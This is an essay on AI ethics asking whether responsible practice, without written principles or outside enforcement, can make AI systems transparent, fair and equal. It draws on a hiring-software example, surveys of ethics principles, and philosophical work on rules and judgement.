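# Is Ethical Practice Enough to Make AI Transparent, Fair and Equal?

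## What would it mean for ethical practice to be enough?

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, much of the field's output has been principles, which are general statements of what AI should be or respect, such as "AI systems should be fair". Companies, governments and professional bodies have issued many principles but found them hard to carry out. Writers in the field use the term "principle-practice gap" for the difference between what an organisation's stated principles require and what its systems and staff do.

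One answer to the gap is that what matters most is good practice in the questions developers ask, the tests they run, the records they keep and the habits they form. Industry and government usually call organised work of this kind "responsible AI". Whether it is enough to make AI transparent, fair and equal depends partly on evidence and partly on what "enough" means, and people who disagree often mean different things by the word.

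### Three principles and one hiring system

A company might advertise a job, get 2,000 applications and use software to score each one by how closely it resembles past applications from people who did well there. A recruiter then reads the top 200, and nobody reads the rest. Employers already buy tools of roughly this sort. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the software company Workday must answer claims that its AI-powered product unlawfully screened out job applicants at other companies. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. The allegation is unproven, but it suggests how much applicants could lose.

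Transparency means that the people concerned can learn what they need to know about a system, its decisions and the conduct of those who run it. The rejected applicant needs to know that software ranked her, roughly what lowered her ranking, and how to object. The recruiter needs to know how far to trust the ranking. A regulator may want the scores of all 2,000 applicants and the company's reasons for buying the tool at all. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue in the Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) that a call for transparency gives no guidance until someone has settled why transparency matters in the case at hand, who is owed it and what form it should take. They also distinguish between interpretable and explainable systems. A system is interpretable if experts can trace how its inputs become outputs, and explainable if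 someone can give an account that justifies the decision to the people it affects. For example, an engineer might show that a two-year gap in employment lowered an applicant's ranking by 300 places without being able to tell her why the gap should count against her.

Fairness means that a system distributes its decisions and errors among people or groups in a justifiable way. Any ranking will place some capable applicants too low. Suppose this one does so to one in ten of the capable men and three in ten of the capable women. The women then bear more of the software's mistakes, and the company owes them a reason. Engineers check for such differences with any of several fairness metrics, which compare measures such as error rates between groups.

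Equality is broader than fairness because it requires that people have equal standing and opportunity in society, not only in a system's outputs. A system that ranks job applicants could apply one defensible standard to everybody, make its mistakes evenly, and still reward unpaid internships that only some applicants could afford. If many employers buy from the same vendor, a person can also receive a low score on one application after another, and a hundred refusals with a common source damage that person's place in the labour market in a way that a single bad refusal does not.

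Official lists of principles often merge fairness and equality, or name only one of them. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples, the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mention fairness but have no heading for equality. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a heading for "equality and non-discrimination" but none for fairness. The hiring example suggests keeping the two apart, because a software team can do more about how its system's errors are distributed than about who could afford an internship. Basl and Sandler trace both to the equal worth and political standing of people, which is probably why the two are so easily confused.

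### What the principles agreed on

The best-known survey of these lists, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is now dated. It collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73 and justice and fairness in 68. The reviewers counted equality under justice and fairness, along with diversity, redress and about fifteen other terms.

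Jobin and colleagues found that the documents shared broad principles but diverged on what those principles meant, why they mattered, what and whom they applied to, and how to carry them out. On transparency, proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. On justice, suggestions ranged from technical standards and testing to a right of appeal and government action. Two organisations could therefore both commit to fairness in hiring, but one might have an engineer correct the training data while the other gave rejected applicants a way to complain. Some of the proposed measures also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets might reduce bias, but gathering them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

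### Practice, and two words for what it does to a principle

Ethical AI practice consists of the steps, habits and judgements by which people who build, buy or run AI try to act well. It includes paperwork and testing, as well as something closer to a disposition. *Want ethical AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, recommends asking questions over making lists, and describes the habit of working out which principle, and which way of applying it, will matter most in a given case.

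Much of ethical practice looks like technical work. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose a field where nearly everyone shares the same moral purpose, so that greed or indifference could not easily explain why people acted differently. They argue that ethical judgements are bound up with choices about what data can stand for. A developer in that field may treat certain features of an escort advertisement as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. That choice looks technical, but it helps decide whom the police take an interest in. Similarly, someone designing a hiring system may decide that "stayed two years" will stand for "good employee". Fourteen interviews cannot show how common the pattern is, but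 the hiring case alone is reason enough to count such choices as part of practice, even when nobody has formally recorded them as ethical decisions.

To operationalise a principle is to translate it into something that people can do or measure, such as a test, a threshold or a procedure. Basl and Sandler give an example from medicine. Respect for a patient's autonomy becomes a requirement of informed consent, which has three conditions: the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, and the patient chooses without pressure. These conditions are still too vague to act on, so hospital committees and professional organisations decide which facts doctors must disclose and how well patients must understand them. Their answers have to differ between emergency rooms and routine clinics. Decades after medicine adopted the principle, people are still refining it.

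Implementing a principle means making a system conform to it, whether or not anyone is following the principle. Operationalising a principle and implementing it can each happen without the other. The hiring team might turn "be fair" into a written limit on how far error rates may differ between men and women, test the system against it before launch, and then find that the system exceeds the limit when the applicant pool changes. The team has operationalised fairness but failed to implement it. Another team might never read the company's list of principles, yet produce a ranking that meets every item on it by asking sensible questions about who could lose out.

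Many writers use one word for both translation and implementation. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at least do so openly, explaining in a note in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* that "operationalisation" covers both. Using one word is a problem because it lets an organisation report the translation as if it were the result.

### Necessary and sufficient

The other pair of terms, "necessary" and "sufficient", comes from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. I must use my key to open it in the normal way, so using the key is necessary, but it may not be sufficient, since somebody may have bolted the door from the inside. Likewise, practice is necessary for a principle if nobody can realise the principle without it, and sufficient if practice alone realises it. AI ethics researchers sometimes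 make this distinction already. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), for example, treats explicability, roughly being open to clear explanation, as necessary but not sufficient for transparency.

In the door example, the key is necessary only for opening the door in the normal way, since a burglar could use a crowbar. Similarly, a hiring system might turn out fair by luck, without ethical practice. Anyone who calls practice necessary presumably means that people cannot *reliably* get fair systems without it, which is a weaker and more believable claim than that they can never get them without it.

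The second refinement concerns the word "if". In the encyclopedia's example, people say that if Solange was present, it was a good seminar. Her contributions may make seminars good, or she may predict which ones will be good and attend those. Suppose, similarly, that companies with thorough ethics records tend to have fairer hiring systems. The record-keeping may have produced the fairness, or regulators may watch these companies closely, which would account for both the records and the fairness. The pattern supports the idea that practice is enough only if the record-keeping produced the fairness.

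Something can also matter without being sufficient. The philosopher J. L. Mackie described causes as parts of a package. A part cannot produce the effect alone, but the whole package can, and it would fail without that part. The key to a door is part of such a package, along with an unfastened bolt and a working lock. Ethical practice may also be part of one, together with law, money and a manager who listens, so showing that it is not enough would not show that it is useless.

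### Three claims that sound like one

"Ethical practice is enough" can mean at least three things.

Saying that ethical practice is enough can mean that it doesn't need stated principles. A team that asks the right questions would then need no written requirement to be fair, though its members may still hold strong commitments they have never written down. Do-Ngoc and Carmel would add that people clarify and rewrite principles as they work with actual data and users, rather than simply applying principles that were finished at the start of the project.

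Saying that ethical practice is enough can mean that a company that behaves ethically on its own needs no outside enforcement, such as inspections, court cases or fines. Many scholars doubt this. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the AI company OpenAI, collects their warnings that principles may stay symbolic when nothing enforces them, and that publishing an ethics statement can replace real accountability. The survey by Carroll and colleagues suggests that customers may not do the enforcing either. They asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI products with different ethical features, and the largest group, 47 per cent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Customer pressure seems even less likely to protect job applicants, because the employer is the customer, and applicants did not choose the software and cannot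 switch to another.

Finally, "enough" can mean that carrying out ethical practice fully and properly will make the system transparent and fair, and make people equals. This is the most ambitious of the three meanings, and it leaves open how to get anyone to practise this way.

A person can hold one of these views and reject another without contradiction. An engineer may think ethics statements are useless but still want government inspections. The head of a professional association may insist on a written code but resent the idea of outsiders enforcing it. A more pessimistic observer could grant that documents and inspectors would add nothing to really good practice, and still deny that such practice would bring about equality, since software teams don't control who went to which school.

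Someone can believe that full ethical practice is enough and still support enforcement, because companies may not carry out the practice in full. A full course of antibiotics may cure an infection, but many patients stop taking the pills once they feel better, so there is good reason to have a nurse check. Similarly, a complete programme of testing and consultation might be all that a fair hiring system needs, but companies might still cut it short when a launch date gets close.

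### The trap in the word "ethical"

The claim that ethical practice is enough becomes trivial if every failure is taken as proof that the practice was not ethical. Suppose a company tests its ranking software, consults applicants and keeps careful records, but the software still ranks capable women too low. A defender of the claim can reply that the company's practice was evidently not ethical, because ethical practice would have worked.

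The reply works because "ethical" has come to imply success, as "cure" does. If practice only counts as ethical when the system turns out fair, then ethical practice is sufficient for fairness by definition. The encyclopedia mentions the old rule that Cockneys are all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells. Given that rule, nobody would learn anything about London by asking Cockneys where they were born. Similarly, a company deciding whether to spend money on an ethics programme can't learn from the reply whether the programme will work.

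The alternative is to define ethical practice by the steps people take. Researchers can then list the steps, find organisations that took them and look at what happened to their systems, and they may find that the steps were not enough. From here on, ethical practice means what people do in trying to act well, whether or not it works.

If ethical practice means only following the steps, an employee who ticks every box without thinking seems to have practised ethics in full. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), on how professionals see AI bias, reports the scholars Herzog and Blank's complaint that treating ethics as a checklist reduces moral reflection to procedural compliance. The complaint is fair against a checklist, but steps can include judgement. With some effort, an outsider can find out whether anyone on the team argued that "stayed two years" was a poor stand-in for a good employee, whether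 they got an answer, and whether anyone could have stopped the launch. The outsider can do this before knowing how the software turned out. Doctors judge one another in much this way. When a surgeon loses a patient, her colleagues can tell whether she operated well or botched the operation.

A critic can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by taking "practice" to mean a half-day workshop and a form. Showing that this is insufficient proves about as little as a defender proves by counting only the successes. The claim that practice carried out in full secures the result should be tested against the best practice anyone can describe.

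## Why have written principles not been enough?

Interest in ethical practice grew out of disappointment with written principles. The lists of AI principles that companies and governments published looked much like a successful model from medicine, the four principles that doctors and ethics committees have long used: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and treat people justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because medical principles depend on conditions that AI developers did not have.

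### What doctors have and developers lack

A doctor and a patient may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get better. Professional codes and the law support this shared aim with a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in someone else's best interests. Mittelstadt points out that developers at a private company have no equivalent of the patient. Their main fiduciary duty is to shareholders, so the interests of the people a system affects have to compete with those of the people who profit from it.

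Hospitals also have budgets, and drug companies have shareholders. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit, while no comparable framework protected people from AI. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the difference in aims is partly a difference in law. The difference still holds in 2026. The woman in the hiring example, whose two-year gap moved her down 300 places, is not anyone's client.

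Doctors also have a longer history of failures to learn from. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later codes gave patients more say, often after serious abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt thought developers would struggle to build a similar history. Unlike surgeons, who usually find out what happened to their patients, developers may never learn how a ranking affected an applicant. When harm does come to light, it is rarely one person's doing.

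AI has since had some notorious failures of its own. In 2020 an algorithm for predicting British pupils' A-level grades proved highly discriminatory, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called it a "mutant algorithm". Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, complain that he said this instead of discussing the design decisions behind it. They have a point, because blaming the algorithm doesn't teach anyone to design better systems. Developers have more past failures to learn from than they had in 2019, but it is unclear how much they have learned.

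Mittelstadt's argument about translating principles into rules bears most directly on whether practice could be enough. People who agree on a principle may still disagree on the rules they derive from it. Everyone at a company may agree to be fair without agreeing to compare error rates between men and women, let alone that a gap of five percentage points is acceptable. Each step needs its own justification. In medicine, review committees, professional societies and past cases supply much of that justification, and doctors rarely reason directly from the four principles. Developers had methods for discussing values during design, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where people are more receptive to such discussions than in companies.

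Finally, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person can carry on working as before. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which researchers pooled the results of earlier studies on codes of ethics at work. They found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, but that a code did have an effect when an organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. The finding is not about AI developers in particular, but there is no obvious reason why they would be an exception.

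Accountability is probably the condition that has changed most since 2019. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and Workday has to answer in court for what its software allegedly did to job applicants. Yet most countries still let people build AI without a licence, and O'Hara (2026) observes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is still no legal demand to be ethical. Even if a law requires a company to test for bias, it can't easily make anyone there care about the result.

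Mittelstadt thought principles would still count as a success if they led to regulation that gave developers real duties to the people affected. He also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

### From "what" to "how"

A less drastic response was to give developers better tools. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) called this moving from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". They searched academic databases and the web, checked more than 1,000 results and reviewed 425 sources that might help someone build an ethical system. They then arranged the tools in a grid, with five principles down the side and seven project stages across the top. The principles were the four from medicine plus explicability, which covers being understandable and accountable. The stages ran from the business case through design, data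 collection, building, testing and deployment to monitoring. A developer worried about justice during testing could find the relevant tools where the two met.

Some boxes had many tools, and the fullest was explicability during testing, where most were statistical tools for working out afterwards what had influenced a decision. Morley and colleagues suspect that these tools were so common because explaining a decision looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Developers trying to avoid harm could also find tools for every stage, such as software that removes unneeded personal data before a program processes it.

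Most tools for doing good were for the planning stages, and very few were for deployment, when a system reaches the public. Few tools helped developers assess a system's effect on individuals, and even fewer helped them assess its effect on society. A hiring team could therefore find many tools for explaining how a system ranked applicants, but few for assessing how the ranking affected them.

Even the tools in the crowded box of the grid had limits. Some tools produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. A lender that refused a woman a mortgage because of her gender could tell her, truthfully, that she would have got it with a much higher income, and never mention her gender. Morley and colleagues, who give this example, judged the statistical explanation tools to be at most necessary and not sufficient. Most of the tools in the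 grid also came with little guidance and took considerable skill to use.

Two years later, members of the same team were more pessimistic, concluding in *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) that almost all the tools were either too flexible or too strict. In the hiring case, a tool that lets the team pick any fairness metric is too flexible, because the team can pick one its system already passes. A tool that sets the same error limit for hiring surgeons and shelf-stackers is too strict. The researchers also noted that some tools could reveal a biased dataset without helping anyone fix it, and that developers too often treated a tool as a one-off compliance test.

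For *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 people who work on AI. Only 13 per cent had used ethical design specifications, while 28 per cent said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were 20 and 24 per cent, so there was much less unmet demand. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and mailing lists, so the results are only a hint. They do fit the complaint that developers had plenty of principles but not enough instructions.

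Developers now have many tools, but Mittelstadt had asked for *proven* methods, and in 2021 Morley and colleagues found little evidence that any of the tools made AI systems easier to govern. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews suggest that people are still working out what a principle requires while they build. This gap between AI and medicine has probably narrowed since 2019 but not closed.

### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

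Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further than Mittelstadt. He calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

Munn calls the principles "meaningless" because their key words are so contested that a company can define them to fit whatever it had already planned. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Critics use the term "ethics shopping" for when a company picks from the many published lists whichever principles justify its existing conduct. Munn thinks a company may not even need to choose among lists when a single word can be interpreted so loosely.

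He calls the principles "isolated" because they enter an industry, and an education system, that mostly ignore ethics. He describes sexism and racism at well-known technology companies, and computing courses that cover ethics only in the last few sessions, if there is time. He also cites interviews at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important, but all of them answered no when asked whether their development work took it into account.

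He calls the principles "toothless" because nobody faces consequences for breaking them. In 2019, for instance, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against its principles, but the council had no power to stop a project.

Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replies that Munn has picked the worst examples. Lundgren relies on a set of guidelines with more than 70 detailed requirements. One requires developers to balance how well a system performs against how easily people can explain it, in a way that suits the setting. Performance may matter more in health care, explanation matters more in policing, and the two matter about equally in recruitment. A hiring team therefore has plenty of discretion, but it can't honestly claim to have met the requirement without considering the trade-off. Lundgren argues more generally that guidelines can require people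 to make a choice and announce it, even when they do not settle what the choice should be.

Lundgren is fairly convincing about meaninglessness, although he helped to write the guidelines he relies on, and one good set isn't evidence of what most companies use. He is less convincing about isolation. He answers that the better guidelines also require organisations to establish an ethical culture, but that requirement is itself only written down, and the companies with the worst cultures seem the least likely to act on it. Lundgren himself grants that it is no "silver bullet". He and Munn hardly disagree about toothlessness. Munn wants lawsuits and fines, and Lundgren accepts that guidelines may need outside enforcement, through regulation or through standards that companies certify themselves against.

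### Ethics washing

The lack of penalties allows ethics washing, or professing ethical commitments for show without changing priorities or conduct. Mittelstadt explains that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable obligations, and that doing so can improve its reputation immediately. Signing may also give lawmakers a reason to hold off on regulation.

Ethics washing is easy to allege but hard to prove, because a company can also mean what it says and still fail. Either way, outsiders see good principles and an unfair product. A better clue is whether the company has ever given something up to keep its commitment, such as by delaying a launch or turning down a contract.

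*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16. In 2024, the peak year, the articles contained 687 uses of "safe" or "safety", 386 of "risk" and seven of "ethics". The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new chief compliance officer, and used the word only to describe his previous job. OpenAI had also filed 52 research articles under the label "Ethics & Safety", but just seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

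The researchers conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a technical idea of safety, which pushed questions of justice to the margins, and they call this ethics washing. Their word counts support the claim that safety absorbed ethics better than the charge of ethics washing, which involves professing ethics, because OpenAI seldom used the word. Its staff could also have worked on unfair outputs under the name of safety, which a word count would not reveal. Choosing which words to count is also tricky, since most of the early uses of "policy" on the site were about reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action, not governance. Establishing ethics washing would require comparing what OpenAI professed with what it did.

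### Does reading a code change what developers decide?

Munn also cites an experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM's code of ethics, and they read a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

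Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and taking company code home. Many were based on dilemmas that programmers had posted in an online forum. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between those who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code of ethics nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the study.

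In a news release from the researchers' university, NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill called it "admirable" of the ACM to keep its code up to date but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The result is weaker than it first appears. On the scenario about users' data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not see it. The gap may be due to chance, or it may be a real effect that a larger study would have detected. The comparison group had also just heard that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only reported what they would do, without pressure from a real boss. In other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect,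 including the study of business students on which McNamara and colleagues modelled their own.

Remembering a real scandal did seem to matter. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal (Dieselgate), in which software detected official emissions tests and kept pollution within the limits only during them. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to build the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. Perhaps the nineteen already cared more about ethics and followed the news for that reason. Still, the finding fits Mittelstadt's picture of a profession that learns from its failures, and it suggests that a vivid case may influence developers more than a general code does.

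### From "not enough" to "useless"

The experiment supports the view that giving people a code does little by itself. Munn's conclusion that principles are useless doesn't follow, because they could still help when an organisation enforces them. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites suggests that they do.

Munn has a better argument, that money and expertise spent on principles are no longer available for more effective work. For this reason he calls the enthusiasm for principles dangerous as well as useless. This could be true of a company that spends its whole ethics budget on a manifesto. But Munn does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to anything better. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have spent it on other publicity.

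Munn's alternatives also rely on principles more than he admits. He recommends consulting the groups that AI harms most, documenting datasets and auditing systems, but Lundgren points out that guidelines already ask for consultation and audits. One of the audit methods Munn praises has developers check at every stage how well their work matches their organisation's principles, which they couldn't do if it had none.

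### What principles are good for

In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley and colleagues compare principles to a constitution. Nobody expects a country's constitution to regulate medical appliances directly, because legislators are supposed to work out the details. *From What to How*, also by Morley and colleagues, treats shared principles as a benchmark people can use to say what they expect and judge what they get.

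A benchmark helps people choose between tools. Suppose the hiring team can afford either software that explains individual rankings or a study of how often the system underrates capable men and capable women. Both are reasonable purchases, and a salesperson could call either one responsible AI. If the team has committed to fairness, it has a reason to pay for the study first. If its priority is letting applicants understand and challenge decisions, it has a reason to start with the explanations. The team can use the principle to argue about the budget, though not to determine how large a gap in errors is tolerable.

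Principles also help people point out when a company has failed to meet them. In Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry’s ethical commitments*, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, discusses Google workers who challenged the company's AI-related contracts with the Israeli government. Google's published principles had not stopped it from taking the work, but Hanna says that unions and others found them useful for organising against it. The workers did not have to argue that Google should have ethical standards for AI, because Google had already published some.

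## Can good practice do without stated principles?

Thoughtful developers might accept that written principles helped Google's workers argue with their employer, and still see no use for such principles in their own work. If they already ask the right questions, telling them to be fair adds little. Philosophers have long argued about how much of good conduct rules can cover, but they mostly agree that applying rules takes judgement.

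### Why no rule applies itself

Suppose the hiring company adopts a rule that its software must not mark applicants down for a career gap if they had a good reason for it. Someone has to decide what a good reason is, so the company writes a second rule that lists illness, study and caring for a relative. Then an applicant explains that she spent two years looking after a neighbour's children. A third rule could cover neighbours, but however many rules the company writes, someone will still have to apply the last one.

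Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people cannot rely on further rules to tell them whether a case falls under a rule, because they would need judgement to apply those rules too. He concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot learn through instruction. A doctor, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to continue a number series by adding two. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is carrying on as before. More explanation may not help, because he could misunderstand that as well. With enough ingenuity, someone can interpret a rule to fit anything a person does. Wittgenstein answered that people normally follow a rule without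 first interpreting it. Other people train them in a customary way of applying it and correct them when they depart from it, which is why he called following a rule a practice.

Shared training can settle how people apply a principle, which weakens Munn's complaint that AI principles are meaningless because companies can interpret them as they like. "Add two" is also open to odd interpretations, but it causes no trouble because schools drill everyone in the same use of it. Doctors learn how much to tell a frightened patient partly by watching other doctors do it. Software perhaps needs a group of people who have learned to apply "be fair" in the same way more than it needs a precise definition.

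If so, practice is necessary, because a principle gives hardly any guidance to people who have no shared way of applying it. But the argument does not show that practice is enough without stated principles, since the teacher who corrects the pupil can still point to the rule "add two".

### Bans and lotteries

If a government banned hiring systems, none would be left to violate a fairness principle, and no developer would have to exercise any judgement. Similar bans already exist. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits systems whose goals carry unacceptable risks, and gives facial recognition as an example.

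A company could also choose 200 of its 2,000 applications at random. On average, nine in ten capable men and nine in ten capable women would miss out, and the company could explain its method to anybody in one sentence. Random selection therefore does rather well by the standards of fairness and transparency in the hiring example.

In both examples, most of the judgement is still needed, but at a different point. Under a ban, officials have to decide whether a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by exam results is a hiring system, and they face the same regress of rules as the company. With the lottery, someone has to see that drawing lots would be fair and decide that its fairness is worth losing nine-tenths of the capable applicants.

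So it remains plausible that people cannot reliably put the principles into effect without good practice by somebody. That somebody need not be a developer, though writers who recommend ethical practice are usually thinking of developers.

### Judgement that nobody could write down

Some philosophers go further and hold that the most important part of good judgement cannot be turned into principles. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that any moral code, however carefully drawn up, would give plainly wrong results in some cases if applied mechanically. He thought a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and he counted this sensitivity as knowledge. For example, she notices that a friend's jokes are covering distress, and noticing this moves her to stay and talk. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein to argue that a person can act consistently without having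 a formula in mind, even an unconscious one.

Jonathan Dancy gave a reason why the formula might not exist. In his view, known as particularism, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. Similarly, a hiring system's use of applicants' sex is a reason to object if the system ranks people by it, but a reason for confidence if the team only uses it to compare error rates between men and women.

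A defender of principles can reply that people should state them more carefully. They could say that borrowers should return things to their rightful owners, and that employers should use applicants' sex for testing but never for ranking. A particularist will then point out that a theatre casting Juliet has reason to consider sex when ranking applicants, and there may always be more exceptions.

McDowell and Dancy have a good argument that no code of ethics could be complete, but that isn't a reason to go without one. The hiring team only needs a principle that works for the software it is building, and it can revise that principle when an awkward case turns up.

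Unstated judgement also makes a company less transparent. If the company tells the rejected applicant that wise and experienced people judged the ranking fair, she has nothing she can check or dispute, even if they were right. For the people affected to learn how a company treats them and why, someone at the company has to put its standards into words.

### Making a principle specific

In a 1990 article, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a way to keep principles without treating them as formulas, which he called specification. People narrow a principle by adding details, such as who must do what, to whom and in which circumstances, until it fits the case. Anyone who follows the narrower version must still be following the original. The hiring team might start with "treat applicants fairly" and narrow it to "do not lower an applicant's ranking for a gap in employment unless the gap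 affects her ability to do this job". The team then has to show that this version fits with the other things it accepts, including the need to fill the job.

Richardson was arguing partly against the idea that people should settle conflicts between principles by weighing them intuitively. That idea comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, and it has supporters in AI ethics. *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal for street lamps that record sound and recognise faces. The lamps might detect gunshots and help the police identify criminals, but they would also record passers-by who had never agreed to it. Andes and colleagues judge that the duty to respect people's choices seems stronger in this case, and conclude that installing the lamps seems impermissible.

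They anticipate the complaint that people will weigh the duties according to their personal opinions. They answer that some disagreement may be unavoidable, and that the method at least identifies which conflict people should discuss. That's true, but it gives a police chief whose intuition favours the lamps little reason to change her mind. Specification would help her and the critics more. They might agree that a street lamp may listen for gunshots but may not store speech or recognise faces, which would remove part of the conflict without anyone having to weigh the duties.

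Onora O'Neill argued in "Practical Principles and Practical Judgment" (2001) that critics who call principles too abstract expect the wrong thing of them. Principles rule out some actions and leave the rest to judgement. She also pointed out that deciding what to do differs from classifying something that already exists, because the action is still to come. Developers are in this position when they begin. They have no finished system to label fair or unfair, and must make one that satisfies fairness, privacy and several other requirements at once.

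Richardson and O'Neill both accept that applying any principle takes judgement, so they disagree with the particularists less than it first seems. In practice, an organisation has to decide whether people should write down the principles they settle on, and the case for doing so is strong because people change jobs. A developer who has learned to spot a poor proxy for "good employee" takes that skill with her when she leaves, but her successor can read a written standard and the reasons for it.

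### Chess, medicine and programming

Standards may also come from the work itself. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. This meaning is narrower than the one in "ethical AI practice". It includes chess and architecture but excludes bricklaying and noughts and crosses.

MacIntyre imagines an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess, and more sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to value the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess requires, and then cheating would deprive him of what he plays for. MacIntyre calls this skill and imagination goods internal to chess. Sweets, like money and fame, are external goods, which people can get in other ways. People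 need honesty, courage and justice to obtain the internal goods of any practice, since they have to accept criticism and give others their due.

Dominic Burbidge of the University of Oxford applies this to programming in *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think* (The New Atlantis, 2025). He accepts that there will always be some hard ethical rules and some need to assess consequences, but he thinks an AI ethics not centred on the people who design the technology can only react to events. He says programmers should work out what is good in programming by doing it, with help from philosophers, and should stay close to the people who use their programs. He wants "medical-programmers" and "legal-programmers" in place of companies that try to build one product for everybody.

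Burbidge admits two doubts about whether programming qualifies. It has no long tradition, and it is not yet clear that programmers are extending their understanding of what their work is for. His main evidence that it does qualify is how much programmers cooperate by sharing code, fixing one another's bugs and building on one another's work.

However, those habits mostly benefit other programmers. Developers could share code generously, write it elegantly and still produce a ranking that treats capable women badly. A programmer can meet the accepted standards of good programming and harm an applicant she has never met, whereas a surgeon who operates superbly has usually helped the patient. MacIntyre allowed that some practices might be evil, and thought people had to judge practices in the light of a whole human life and a moral tradition. Programming could acquire standards that take account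 of the people whom software affects, but somebody would have to argue for them.

Brian Boyd makes a different objection in *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (The New Atlantis, 2026), a short reply to Burbidge. He writes that virtuous computer scientists are "necessary but insufficient", and objects that Burbidge does not explain who will employ them. His example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and, by his account, as it changed, pushed out many of the programmers who held to its founding ideal. Boyd wants well-ordered companies that pursue profit only so far as it comes from helping people flourish.

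MacIntyre argued that practices cannot survive for long without institutions, as medicine needs hospitals, but that institutions have to pursue money and power and so tend to corrupt the practices that depend on them. Boyd doesn't argue for the "necessary" half of his claim, and one company's history cannot establish the other half. Still, it is hard to see how a virtuous programmer could delay a launch at a company that punishes people for suggesting it. Boyd also asks for a clearer account of what different traditions mean by flourishing, which amounts to asking for stated principles.

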